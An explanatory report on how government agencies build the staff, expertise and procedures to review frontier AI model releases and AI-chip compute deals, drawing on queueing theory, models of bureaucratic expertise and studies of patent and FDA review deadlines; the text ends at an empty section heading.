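# How regulators build the capacity to review frontier AI releases and compute deals

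## What is reviewed, by whom, and what review capacity consists of

In frontier AI review, government agencies examine a powerful AI model, or a transaction in the computing power behind such models, and decide what to do about it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available when its developer releases it. A compute deal transfers AI computing power, or control over it, through chip exports, data centre leases, rentals of remote access to data centres, or investments in companies that own them. Agencies have reviewed exports, investments and mergers for decades, but reviewing models is much newer. According to the OECD, the first government-backed body for it grew out of a British task force that began work in April 2023.

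Review capacity is an agency's ability to reach sound, timely and legally defensible decisions on the cases it receives. It differs from legal power, which a legislature can grant in one sentence. An agency may have the power to recall a model but no staff who can tell when to use it.

### Four legal acts

Press reports tend to call any contact between a developer and a government "vetting". The word covers four legal acts, which differ in what the agency may demand and whether it can stop a release or deal.

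Model notification requires a developer to formally tell an agency that a model exists, has crossed a legal threshold or is about to be released. Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, a developer has two weeks to do so once a model meets the Act's computing threshold, and must include information proving that the model meets it. The agency can demand a complete and truthful filing, but the filing does not delay the release. California's SB 53 works similarly. The California State Assembly's analysts noted that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

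Under voluntary pre-release access, a developer lets an agency test a model before the public can use it. The agency may ask for more time or detail but cannot insist, and the developer can stop offering access. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) depends on this kind of access, as does the American scheme under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which disclaims any mandatory licence. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that UK AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models, which for Anthropic would be the second time in a month.

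Licensing shifts the burden to the applicant, because the act is unlawful until the agency permits it. The applicant cannot proceed without an answer, so the agency can demand nearly any relevant document, and it can stop the act by refusing a license. The United States licenses exports of advanced chips but not model releases.

After-the-fact investigation begins when the model is already in use or the deal has closed. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had powers of this kind since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model directly, down to the source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can even have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues",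 according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A recall can shut down a service that the developer hosts, but it cannot retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Pre-release review, an agency's examination of a model before the public can use it, can therefore rest merely on an invitation or on a power to refuse release, and the term does not specify which. The effect of a review also depends on what the law provides if the agency has not decided by its deadline. In American merger control, the parties may close their deal once the waiting period ends unless the agency has demanded more information, whereas an exporter must keep waiting until it has a licence. Overworked staff will thus let risky mergers through under the first rule and delay harmless shipments under the second.

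### Four kinds of compute deal

An export-licensing agency reviews chip exports, which in the United States is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its review covers more than the hardware. For some advanced chips, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the applicant to have an independent laboratory test every shipment and to list remote users who are located, or whose parent companies are headquartered, in China or seven other places.

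A company in Shanghai can rent time on processors in Kuala Lumpur without any chips being shipped to it. BIS also regulates this remote access, by licensing exports of the chips. Under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

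The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and offices are members. CFIUS can negotiate or impose conditions on a deal and can refer it to the President for a decision.

Mergers go to a competition authority. In the United States, the parties file with both the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, and the two agencies then decide which will take the case, a step the FTC calls clearance. Partnerships are harder to classify. A cloud company may take a minority stake in an AI developer that then spends the money on the cloud company's computing services, and the authority often has to decide first whether this amounts to a merger.

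### One case from filing to appeal

Suppose an American server maker wants to send 5,000 AI chips to a Malaysian-owned data centre near Johor. One of the operator's many tenants is the subsidiary of a Chinese company. The review procedure in this example comes mostly from *Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, which govern export licences.

At intake, a clerk enters the application in the electronic licensing system. The legal time limit runs from that entry, so the record has to show the date, the sender and exactly what they submitted.

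A licensing officer then checks whether the filing is complete. If the officer and the applicant cannot fix a crucial gap, the agency returns the application with a list of its deficiencies, and a resubmission counts as a new case. This check protects the timetable, because otherwise the review period would run out while the agency waited for missing documents. CFIUS starts its 45-day review only after Treasury staff have found a notice complete. For mergers, the practice guide *During the Initial Waiting Period* describes an FTC office that checks filings for technical compliance and is linked to the Justice Department by a computer tracking system.

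The next step is triage, the sorting of cases by risk so that scarce staff time goes to those that need it most. It requires an officer who has seen many filings. Within days of registration, BIS can return an application that never needed a licence, approve an easy one, announce that it intends to refuse, or refer the case to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments can also waive review of whole classes of cases in advance. The Johor application, which involves a Chinese tenant, is referred. The officer should record the reason for each decision so that others can later check which cases were wrongly let through. Newer regimes have yet to settle how triage will work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of AI incident reports among the design choices that California faces.

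A case officer handles the information request with an investigator's help. They ask for the tenant list, the rental contracts and a network diagram, and may ask American officials abroad to establish who the recipient is and how far to trust it. The file should include every question and answer with its date. A licence obtained with a false statement is void from the day of issue, but the regulator needs this record to prove what the applicant said.

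The agency needs an engineer for the technical analysis. The remote-access rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export rules' measure of computing power. If each chip counts for 15,800 units, about the rating of Nvidia's H100, the 600 chips that the Chinese-owned tenant will rent total 9.48 million, which is under the threshold. But the tenant will also rent 300 identical chips at the operator's second site, which add 4.74 million and bring the total to 14.22 million, over the threshold. The rule adds sites together if they are "linked", that is, if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The outcome therefore depends on how the network is configured. The engineer should record the calculation and its assumptions so that a colleague could repeat it.

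Working from the same facts, a lawyer must determine whether the connection the engineer found meets the legal definition, where the tenant's ultimate parent has its headquarters, and what the exporter knew. The lawyer records this analysis in a memorandum that ties each finding to a provision. Under *Part 750*, a department that recommends refusal must cite both the statute and the regulation behind its view, and a department that sends no reasoned recommendation in time is treated as having no objection. Outside lawyers will read the result closely, and Morrison Foerster already call some of the new rule's statements about earlier data-centre arrangements "contestable".

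An official with the authority to do so must sign the decision. If the departments disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees, with the President as the final level. Before refusing an application, BIS must send the applicant a letter giving the legal basis for the refusal, the reasons for it as far as national security allows, any changes that would lead BIS to reconsider, and the name of an official to contact.

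BIS might approve the shipment on the condition that the Chinese-owned tenant stays under a fixed amount of computing power and the operator keeps the two sites separate. Someone has to draft conditions that an engineer can measure and a lawyer can enforce, and the licence should state how to check them. A compliance officer then checks them and keeps the operator's reports and an inspection log. The Congressional Research Service notes that one lead agency does this monitoring in foreign-investment cases. The monitoring has no natural end, because a tenant can grow or change owners long after the chips arrive.

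If BIS refuses instead, the exporter can appeal. The agency then needs a lawyer to defend the decision and, ideally, an official who had no part in it to hear the case. Both work from the file, so a gap missed in the first week becomes a serious problem at this point. The appeal ruling should go back to the triage officers in searchable form.

A model notification would pass through much the same stages, though the technical questions are less settled. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists some that arise just in counting the computing power used for training, such as whether to include the computing power used to generate synthetic training data, and whether to count the repeated part twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. The paper presents these questions as reasons not to regulate by computing threshold,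 but the staff of an agency whose statute already contains such a threshold must answer them the same way for every developer. The later stages may also be missing. Wilson Sonsini point out that the American executive order sets no response times and leaves developers little means of challenging the government's classification of a model.

### Analysts, legal expertise and casework habits

To review the Johor case, an agency needs analysts, here the engineer and the investigator. In a case about a model, the analysts would include people who can test what the model does. The agency also needs legal expertise for the memorandum, the conditions and the appeal, and casework habits, which are shared routines for logging, sorting, investigating, deciding and recording cases and for learning from past ones. It can hire engineers and lawyers, but it has to develop its own searchable archive of decisions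 and a shared sense among staff of what an ordinary filing looks like.

That is why excellent model testers can still lack review capacity. Reviewers must go beyond reporting findings and make binding decisions that may be challenged. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, credited UK AISI with world-class technical capacity but found it dependent on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). UK AISI's staff have had no occasion to refuse an application and defend the refusal.

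A licensing bureau can have the opposite problem. Its officers may know export classifications thoroughly but never have had to judge whether two data centres work as one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) is weak evidence of this. It credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the remote-access rule, but politics could explain the arrangement just as well. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, and Ball and Ramakrishnan, in 2025, all describe American agencies as short of AI expertise, but they assume the shortage rather than measure it.

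Staff may bring working habits from earlier jobs. Christoph contrasts the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the EU's rules for large online platforms. That team had a larger staff and years of experience with competition cases. Toner and Fist suggest another route, which is to start a new body on a modest task, such as running a register of frontier models, as a "seed crystal" for greater capacity. Whether light duties teach an agency to handle heavier ones is an empirical question that their workshops could not settle.

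### Established reviewers and new AI offices

An established reviewer is a body that was already deciding individual filings before it received AI cases. A new AI office is a body that a government created for AI, or assigned AI filings, and that had no earlier experience with comparable cases.

| Body | Type | Role |
|---|---|---|
| BIS | Established reviewer | Licenses exports of chips and other sensitive goods |
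| CFIUS | Established reviewer | Reviews foreign investment in American businesses for security risks |
| Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department | Established reviewers | Divide American merger cases between them |
| Competition and Markets Authority | Established reviewer | Britain's merger authority, which has examined AI partnerships |
| EU AI Office | New AI office | Supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission |
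| CAISSI | New AI office | The US Commerce Department's testing centre, founded as the AI Safety Institute and called CAISI from June 2025 until 2026 |
| UK AISI | New AI office | Tests models and has no regulatory powers |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | New AI office | Receives reports of serious AI incidents |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | New AI office | A financial regulator that houses the state's office for frontier developers |

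Some bodies fit neither type well. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was registering recommendation algorithms before it began taking filings for generative AI. The US National Security Agency, whose director decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, has deep technical skill but has not traditionally ruled on companies' filings. Independent verification organisations are private bodies that, under some proposals, governments would license to check developers' safety claims.

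### Uneven evidence

Few studies measure AI review directly, because most of the review work is too recent and much of it is secret. CFIUS will not confirm that it has received a filing. The White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISSI has stopped releasing its research, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

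The remaining evidence varies in kind and strength. Theory can show what follows from assumptions about workload and deadlines, but not whether those assumptions hold. Experiments on older agencies provide the best evidence of cause and effect, but they involve other kinds of cases. Official records count filings, staff and days, and seldom show whether a decision was right. Case reports can explain how a particular review went wrong, but journalists choose cases that did go wrong. The first AI filings are direct evidence, but they cover only a few months so far. Costed proposals contain estimates of what will be needed. Lessons from older agencies should apply best to intake, completeness checks and record-keeping, which hardly differ between a chip licence and a model notification, and are least reliable for technical analysis.

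## What theory predicts about workload, deadlines and expertise

Even a review team that can keep up with its caseload on average will miss many deadlines. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of how many.

### A review team as a queue

In the simplest model, one team takes cases in the order they arrive. It receives λ cases a month on average and could finish μ a month if it always had work. If λ is less than μ, the average time from filing to decision is 1/(μ − λ) months, and the share of cases that take longer than t months is e^(−(μ − λ)t). Both results depend only on the team's spare capacity, μ − λ.

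The formulas rest on the strong assumptions that filings arrive at random and independently of one another, and that the length of a review also varies at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones. They also assume that the team works on one case at a time, never abandons one, and keeps the same pace as the backlog grows.

Suppose a team can finish three cases a month and has one month to decide each, much like the 30-day access period in the American voluntary scheme. These numbers are invented to illustrate a general pattern.

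| Filings a month (λ) | Share of time the team is busy | Average time to decision | Cases open at once, on average | Share taking over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.5 months | 0.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 1 month | 2 | 37% |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3.3 months | 9 | 74% |

Between the last two rows, the workload rises by about a third, but the average time more than triples. The team with two filings a month misses more than a third of its deadlines even though it is idle a third of the time, so a budget office that looked only at idle time might wrongly conclude that it is overstaffed. To get the late share down to 5% with 2.7 filings a month, the agency would need a team able to finish 5.7 a month, which would be idle more than half the time. But small additions help a great deal when a team is close to its limit. Raising its pace from 3 cases a month to 3.3 would halve the average time,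 from 3.3 months to 1.7.

Real filings would probably take longer to decide than this. Developers may time their releases to answer a rival's, so that several models arrive together. If cases still average two a month but arrive in groups of three, the average time to decision doubles from one month to two. Large differences in difficulty also cause delays. If nine cases in ten need three days of work and the tenth needs 72, the average case still takes about ten days of work, but the average time to decision again rises to about two months, because easy cases have to wait behind the hard one.

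If the team in the last example takes cases strictly in order, an easy case that needs three days of work takes 55 days to finish. If the team instead uses triage, setting the hard case aside whenever an easy one arrives, easy cases take less than four days on average, while hard cases go from about 4.1 months to 5. The agency meets far more of its deadlines without hiring anyone. But the cases that still run late are the hard ones, and in AI review those are likely to include the most dangerous models. Putting hard cases first would not get them done on time either, because the work alone takes 72 days. The agency would have to put more people on the case or extend the deadline. The team could also misclassify a dangerous model as easy and give it only three days of review.

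### What happens when time runs out

The law's default rule determines who bears the risk when the regulator misses a deadline. If the law allows release after the deadline, the public bears it. With 2.7 filings a month in the example, about two models a month would be released before the team had finished reviewing them, assuming it still completes late reviews. The developer loses nothing from the agency's understaffing, so it has little reason to want it fixed.

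If the law bars release until the agency decides, no model goes out unreviewed, but about nine are waiting at any time. The wait harms developers and their would-be customers, and gives developers a reason to lobby for more reviewers or for abolishing the review. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, a study of product approval, points out that a delay which a large company can absorb may cripple a start-up. Delays can also keep products from being developed at all, a loss that goes unseen. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, describes an analysis of drugs approved between 1999 and 2005, which found that manufacturers were less likely to develop drugs for diseases where the American regulator took longer to review them.

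In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI proposed requiring the most capable models to undergo evaluation by the testing centre CAISSI, then called CAISI, before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a model. If it missed a statutory deadline for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

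Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Her main objection to the evaluation requirement is that it "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The busier CAISI is, the more models would pass without a finished evaluation, so the requirement would be weakest when many powerful models arrived at once. She expects staff to be more of a bottleneck than computing power. Testing a finished model takes little computing power compared with training one, but the people who can design the tests are scarce and AI companies pay them well.

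OpenAI's blueprint postpones the requirement until the centre has enough expertise and capacity. This would protect the centre in its first years, but not if filings rose later. In the queueing example, a rise from 2 to 2.7 filings a month is enough to double the share of reviews that finish late.

Khan suggests either matching funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. Judging by the queueing formula, these would have very different effects. A second month would cut the share of late reviews from 37% to 14% for the team with two filings a month, but only from 74% to 55% for the team with 2.7. An extension would mostly help an agency that could already almost keep up with its filings.

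Under OpenAI's blueprint, the developer would be free to release a model even if the evaluation were finished on time. The blueprint relies on disclosure of the findings before release and liability afterwards. Khan considers this workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophes, which a lawsuit does not undo. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse releases that fail its tests. That is a much stronger power, but the framework leaves open what happens to a model whose tests are late.

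Staff may also respond to a deadline by deciding sooner on less evidence, which the queueing model does not allow for. *The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) models a single reviewer who watches evidence accumulate about a product's quality and dangers, and approves the product once the evidence is good enough to outweigh the value of waiting for more. The model treats a deadline as a bonus for deciding in time. The bonus speeds up decisions but also raises the rate of wrongful approvals, often more than proportionally. Under many conditions it even makes the timing of decisions less predictable. The paper cites drug approvals as a case where deadlines came with both faster reviews and more errors. An agency that meets all its deadlines may therefore have enough staff, or it may be understaffed and meeting them by making worse decisions.

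### Why officials would invest in expertise

The team's pace depends on how much the reviewers know, but the queueing model takes that pace as given. Several political scientists have modelled why officials would make the effort to learn.

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models a legislature and an official over two periods. The official is either a "zealot", who cares about policy, or a "slacker", who cares only about pay, and the legislature cannot tell which. Either type can, at some personal sacrifice, become an expert who can foresee what a policy will lead to. Much of this expertise, such as mastery of the agency's records system, is worth little elsewhere. By the second period, private employers pay better than the government. The legislature cannot offer bonuses for expertise, but it can offer discretion, a wider range of decisions that the official may make.

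In this model, slackers never invest in expertise, because they place no value on discretion, and they leave for better pay. Zealots invest if the influence they expect is worth more to them than the effort and the lost wages. Job security makes them willing to give up more, because they can use that influence later only if they still have the job. The legislature must therefore choose between experts with strong views and no experts, and cannot have the neutral experts that civil-service reformers hoped for.

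The arrangement fails if jobs are very insecure, if expertise is too hard to acquire, if government pay is far too low, or if the official's aims differ too much from the legislature's. It also fails if nearly all potential recruits are zealots, because each can then leave the hard work to a successor who cares just as much.

An export-licensing bureau meets these conditions fairly well as long as its jobs are secure. Its officers decide real cases, and their detailed knowledge of past licences has limited value elsewhere. The model predicts that the officers who stay will know their files and hold firm opinions about export control. A new AI office seems to meet the conditions much less well. CAISSI has been renamed twice, UK AISI has no regulatory decisions for its staff to make, and AI companies can outbid both for staff. The model predicts that staff at such offices will have short careers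 there and invest little in the agency's procedures and case history.

That prediction may not hold for three reasons. In Gailmard and Patty's model, expertise is worth more to both sides when a policy's effects are more uncertain, and few policies have effects as uncertain as those on frontier AI. Researchers who care about AI risk may also value the freedom to choose what to test, which is a kind of discretion even without legal power. Finally, their model covers expertise that loses value outside the agency, whereas private employers pay for the ability to test AI systems. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that the personnel policies that keep motivated experts differ greatly depending on whether their expertise keeps its value outside the agency. An AI office employs both kinds of people, so it may need separate career systems for its model testers and case officers.

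Huber and McCarty's *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance* models officials who may fail to do what they intend. An official aims at an outcome and misses by a random amount of up to Ω in either direction, so a larger Ω means lower capacity. The law specifies a range of acceptable outcomes, and an official who lands outside it is penalized if caught. The legislature sees only the outcome, which chance can push outside the range when an official tried to comply or inside it when they didn't.

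Low capacity makes programmes work badly. It also gives officials less reason to obey the law, since trying to comply gives them less protection from the penalty. When the expected penalty is small, the most that any law can change officials' behaviour is inversely proportional to the possible error, Ω, so doubling Ω halves that maximum.

Lawmakers can therefore write narrow rules for an established reviewer and expect its officers to apply them roughly as written. A new AI office that often misjudged models in its tests would need more latitude, and lawmakers might decide the law was not worth passing. A companion article, *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), concludes that politicians with low-capacity agencies are trapped because they have little incentive to reform either the agencies or the courts. *Trust and Policy Capacity* (Sisak and Swank, 2026) adds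 that low capacity can also be deliberate. In a polarised society, politicians who are sceptical of a policy may choose less capable officials, which makes it harder for their successors to carry the policy out.

In Gailmard and Patty's model, legislators give an agency discretion as a reward for expertise, but in Huber and McCarty's they can also do so to accommodate its incompetence. A statute that gives an AI office broad discretion is therefore poor evidence that the office is good at its job.

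The third approach, reputation, explains how an agency might gain power by its own efforts. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an agency's reputation as the beliefs that its audiences hold about its abilities, intentions, history and mission. *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter's history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), argues that a reputation for competence and vigilance was the main source of the agency's power over the drug industry and also one of the main limits on that power. The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects, helped it win wider powers from Congress in 1962.

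*Protection without Capture* models a regulator that treats approval as irreversible, because recalling a harmful product does not restore the agency's reputation. The regulator therefore keeps waiting for evidence even after the expected benefits exceed the expected dangers, and approves only when pressure from patients and companies outweighs the value of what it could still learn. Early evidence matters most. In a simple case where the first month of testing halves the regulator's uncertainty (measured as a variance), the third month removes only a twelfth of the original amount.

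The model predicts faster approval for companies that have submitted many products, because the regulator starts with a better idea of how careful they are. Up to a point, this holds even for a company whose safety record is known to be below average. An established reviewer should therefore be quicker with familiar applicants than with new ones. It should lose some of that speed when experienced staff leave, since, as Carpenter notes, they take knowledge of particular firms and cases with them.

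A new AI office has no such history, so Carpenter's model predicts long reviews if the law lets the office wait. The office could learn quickly, though, because there are only about five frontier developers, by Khan's count, and it would see the same ones repeatedly. The value of that experience depends on whether a developer's past conduct is a good guide to its next AI model. Carpenter's model assumes that each firm's carefulness stays stable, which may be a poor assumption when the technology and the safety teams change from year to year.

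Concern for its reputation can also make a regulator too cautious. *Drug Kingpin*, Issues in Science and Technology's critical review of Carpenter's book, objects that approving a harmful drug and delaying a useful one both hurt the public but have very different consequences for the regulator. How much this applies to AI again depends on the default rule. If a model can be released once the review deadline passes, the agency might escape blame for a dangerous model it never approved, and concern for its reputation would then give it less reason to finish the review.

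### Dependence on the reviewed companies

In all of these models, the regulator needs information that the companies have. According to capture theory, best known in the economist George Stigler's version, companies can turn regulation to their own advantage. Large firms have the most to gain and find it easiest to organise, so they obtain rules and decisions that burden their smaller competitors. Stigler advised scholars to infer a policy's real purpose from who benefits, whatever its official purpose.

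AI companies have two obvious ways to influence their reviewers, through information and through jobs. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the testing centre would work with developers on methods for measuring recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to speed up AI development), and developers would supply their own measurements. Khan argues that whoever defines such a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, even if the agency formally writes it. A tester who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason not to antagonise it. Khan considers movement between the companies and the agency close to unavoidable, since hardly anyone else has the necessary expertise. She proposes requiring published methods, independent validation, recusal from cases involving former employers and a waiting period before staff move from one to the other.

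The usual reply is that people from industry know what to look for. Someone who has trained frontier models can tell when a developer has tested its safeguards under unrealistically easy conditions, and might save the agency weeks. A less familiar reply is that if private employers paid enough for regulatory expertise, even officials with no interest in policy would acquire it, although many would then leave. Gailmard and Patty call such officials "slackers", and in their model slackers never learn, but only because Gailmard and Patty assume that learning does too little for a slacker's future wages.

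The prospect of a later job in industry encourages officials to learn their work well if companies hire for the ability to assemble a flawless filing, but it corrupts them if companies hire those who were lenient. Recusal and waiting periods reduce the risk of corruption, though they also make government work less attractive to the specialists an AI office most needs.

In Carpenter's model, large and old firms get faster approvals even if they have no political influence, because the regulator knows them better. Favourable treatment of large developers is therefore not enough to establish capture. To test for capture, he proposes comparing firms with similar numbers of earlier submissions. If large firms' advantage comes from familiarity, it should shrink or disappear in that comparison, and if it persists, capture becomes more plausible. Political influence can also add to the advantage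 that familiarity gives.

### What only data can settle

None of the theoretical models includes the number of staff hours a frontier AI review takes, or how much that varies between AI models. An agency could estimate both from its own records if it logged filing dates, decision dates and the hours spent on each case. This would take time, because chance could easily hide the difference between a true late share of 14% and one of 37% in only ten reviews. On average, one or two of the ten would be late at 14%, and about four at 37%.

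Other questions need evidence about what staff do, as well as how long they take. Theorists can only make assumptions about whether reviewers cut corners near a deadline and whether former industry employees decide differently from their colleagues. Answering these questions requires judging whether past decisions were right, which is hard when the harm is rare or the agency never learns what a refused AI model would have done.

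Even the number of refusals is an ambiguous measure of an agency's effectiveness. If companies expect a strict review, they may hold back their worst products, so an effective agency could refuse very few. Carpenter argues that strict review cannot deter every bad submission, because an agency that received only good products would stop looking closely, and companies would then start submitting bad ones. Some bad submissions should therefore keep arriving, but theory does not predict how many an AI office should catch.

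## Experiments and natural experiments on older review agencies

Patent offices, drug regulators and food inspectorates decide enough cases for researchers to measure how deadlines, training and supervision affect decisions. Researchers have run a few experiments, in which they randomly assigned a new practice to staff or sites. More often they have used natural experiments, in which a promotion, a new law or a lottery inside the agency changed conditions for some cases but not for similar ones.

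### Less time per case

The US Patent and Trademark Office gives examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts that number at almost every promotion. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used those cuts to study the effects of giving reviewers less time. The estimates below come from that working paper, and a journal version followed in 2017.

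A patent examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications, and rejects claims that are not new or would have been obvious to a specialist. This takes 19 hours on average. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so the examiner must grant one unless they can state a reason for refusal. A shortage of time therefore favours the applicant.

The data cover about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. Supervisors assign applications within each technical group more or less at random. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion, because examiners who win promotion might have been lenient all along. The table shows the hours for patents in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, beside the estimated change in the share of applications granted across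 all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Change in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, after separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | n/a | n/a |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | +6.4 | +1.6 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | +10.2 | +3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | +13.5 | +5.0 |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | +16.1 | +7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | +19.0 | +10.8 |

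Examiners' time per application roughly halves between the bottom and top grades, and their grant rate rises by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The patent office granted 68% of all applications in the data. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that this rate would have been about 14 points lower if every examiner had been given as many hours as a GS-7 examiner, which amounts to some 60,000 to 80,000 fewer patents a year.

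The extra grants could come from weaker supervision rather than lack of time. At the last two promotions in the table, examiners also gain the right to sign decisions without a superior's approval. Those two steps account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points in the right-hand column, so weaker supervision could explain more than half of the lower estimate. Frakes and Wasserman reply that rejections for obviousness fall more than other kinds. These rejections take the most work, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents, but an examiner who was just slacking would have no particular reason to drop them. Grant rates also jump at promotion and then drift down while the examiner stays in the grade, falling about 7 points below their starting level after nine years or more at GS-14. Gradually looser supervision would probably push them up instead. *Frakes & Wasserman on Time-Crunched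 Patent Examiners* (2014), a post on the legal blog Written Description by the paper's discussant at a conference, favours lack of time over outdated knowledge and capture by applicants as the explanation.

It is harder to establish whether the extra grants were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman had no direct measure of validity, so they checked whether owners paid to renew their patents. Patents from GS-14 examiners were nearly 22 points less likely to be renewed at four years than patents from GS-7 examiners, and 42 points less likely at eight. These drops look too large to come from the extra grants alone. If examiners grant about 54% of applications when given a GS-7's hours and 73% when given a GS-14's, the extra patents make up only about a quarter of the GS-14 total. Even if owners abandoned every one of them, the renewal rate could fall by no more than 26 points. Later patents also cite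 GS-14 patents about as often as they cite GS-7 patents. The evidence that examiners with less time grant more patents is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they grant worse ones.

Whether overworked AI reviewers err towards approval or refusal will depend on who has to justify the decision. In export licensing, a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection, so an overworked department could drift towards approval, much as patent examiners do.

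Patent examiners who have spent longer in a grade reject more applications for obviousness, perhaps because they have learned to build the argument. Their next promotion then cuts the time they have to make it. An AI office that raised its senior reviewers' quotas could likewise lose some of the benefit of their experience. It would also have to revisit its time allotments as models change. The patent office had left most of its own unchanged since 1976, apart from adding two hours per application in 2010.

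### Approvals just before a deadline

A patent examiner's hours are an internal target, whereas the FDA has worked to outside deadlines since 1992. That year, Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, in exchange for decisions on a timetable. Priority drugs, mostly those for diseases without a good treatment, had a six-month limit. Other drugs had 12 months, later cut to ten. The agency had to meet the limit for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. A late drug did not go on sale automatically. Unlike both default rules in the queueing example, this arrangement penalized the agency itself for being late.

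In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. They estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, the chance in the sixth month was eight times that in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approvals were unusually rare in the sixth month. When the limit for other drugs went from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. This pattern is hard to explain by anything other than the deadlines.

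They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others, to see whether the pre-deadline drugs turned out worse. The comparison covered 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006 and adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience. The pre-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of later needing a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had about 70% more safety alerts. Companies discontinued particular doses or forms of these drugs more often too, but that difference could be due to chance.

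With so few drugs, the size of these effects is very uncertain. The reported standard errors imply a 95% range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals. The drugs approved near the deadline were also not a random selection. Troublesome drugs may take longer to review, and so finish late even if the agency does not rush them. Carpenter and his co-authors tried to rule this out by matching similar drugs, and by comparing the pre-deadline group with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992. Both checks supported the original result. But their sample excludes drugs the agency rejected, so it cannot show whether deadlines also cause hasty rejections.

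The FDA has disputed this line of research from the start. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) reported a similar link in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and FDA officials challenged it in a letter the same year. The 2012 study covers a longer period and reports the link again. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli's *Time Enough for Safety*, a comment co-written by two of the letter's signatories, criticized that study too. The officials were defending their own agency's record, but they also knew its files better than any outsider. The bunching of approvals is about as well established as any finding in this literature. The harm to safety is plausible and fits Carpenter and Grimmer's prediction that deadlines increase wrongful approvals, but the evidence for it comes from a small and contested set of cases.

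If haste does harm, it may do so at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of a drug's label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a "rush to finalize drug labels". Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers than drugs reviewed before deadlines were introduced. It is less clear whether approvals right at the deadline skipped the committee more often than other approvals, since the team found a significant difference in only one of its two models.

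The nearest equivalent of a drug label in AI review is the set of conditions on a licence or release. Staff draft these near the end of a review too, as in the Johor example. An agency could set an earlier internal deadline for the technical findings, so that staff do not have to draft the conditions in the final week. It could also plot its decisions against the days left before the time limit. If there were a spike just before the limit, managers would know which files to reread, though the spike would not prove that those decisions were bad.

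### Habits from the first year

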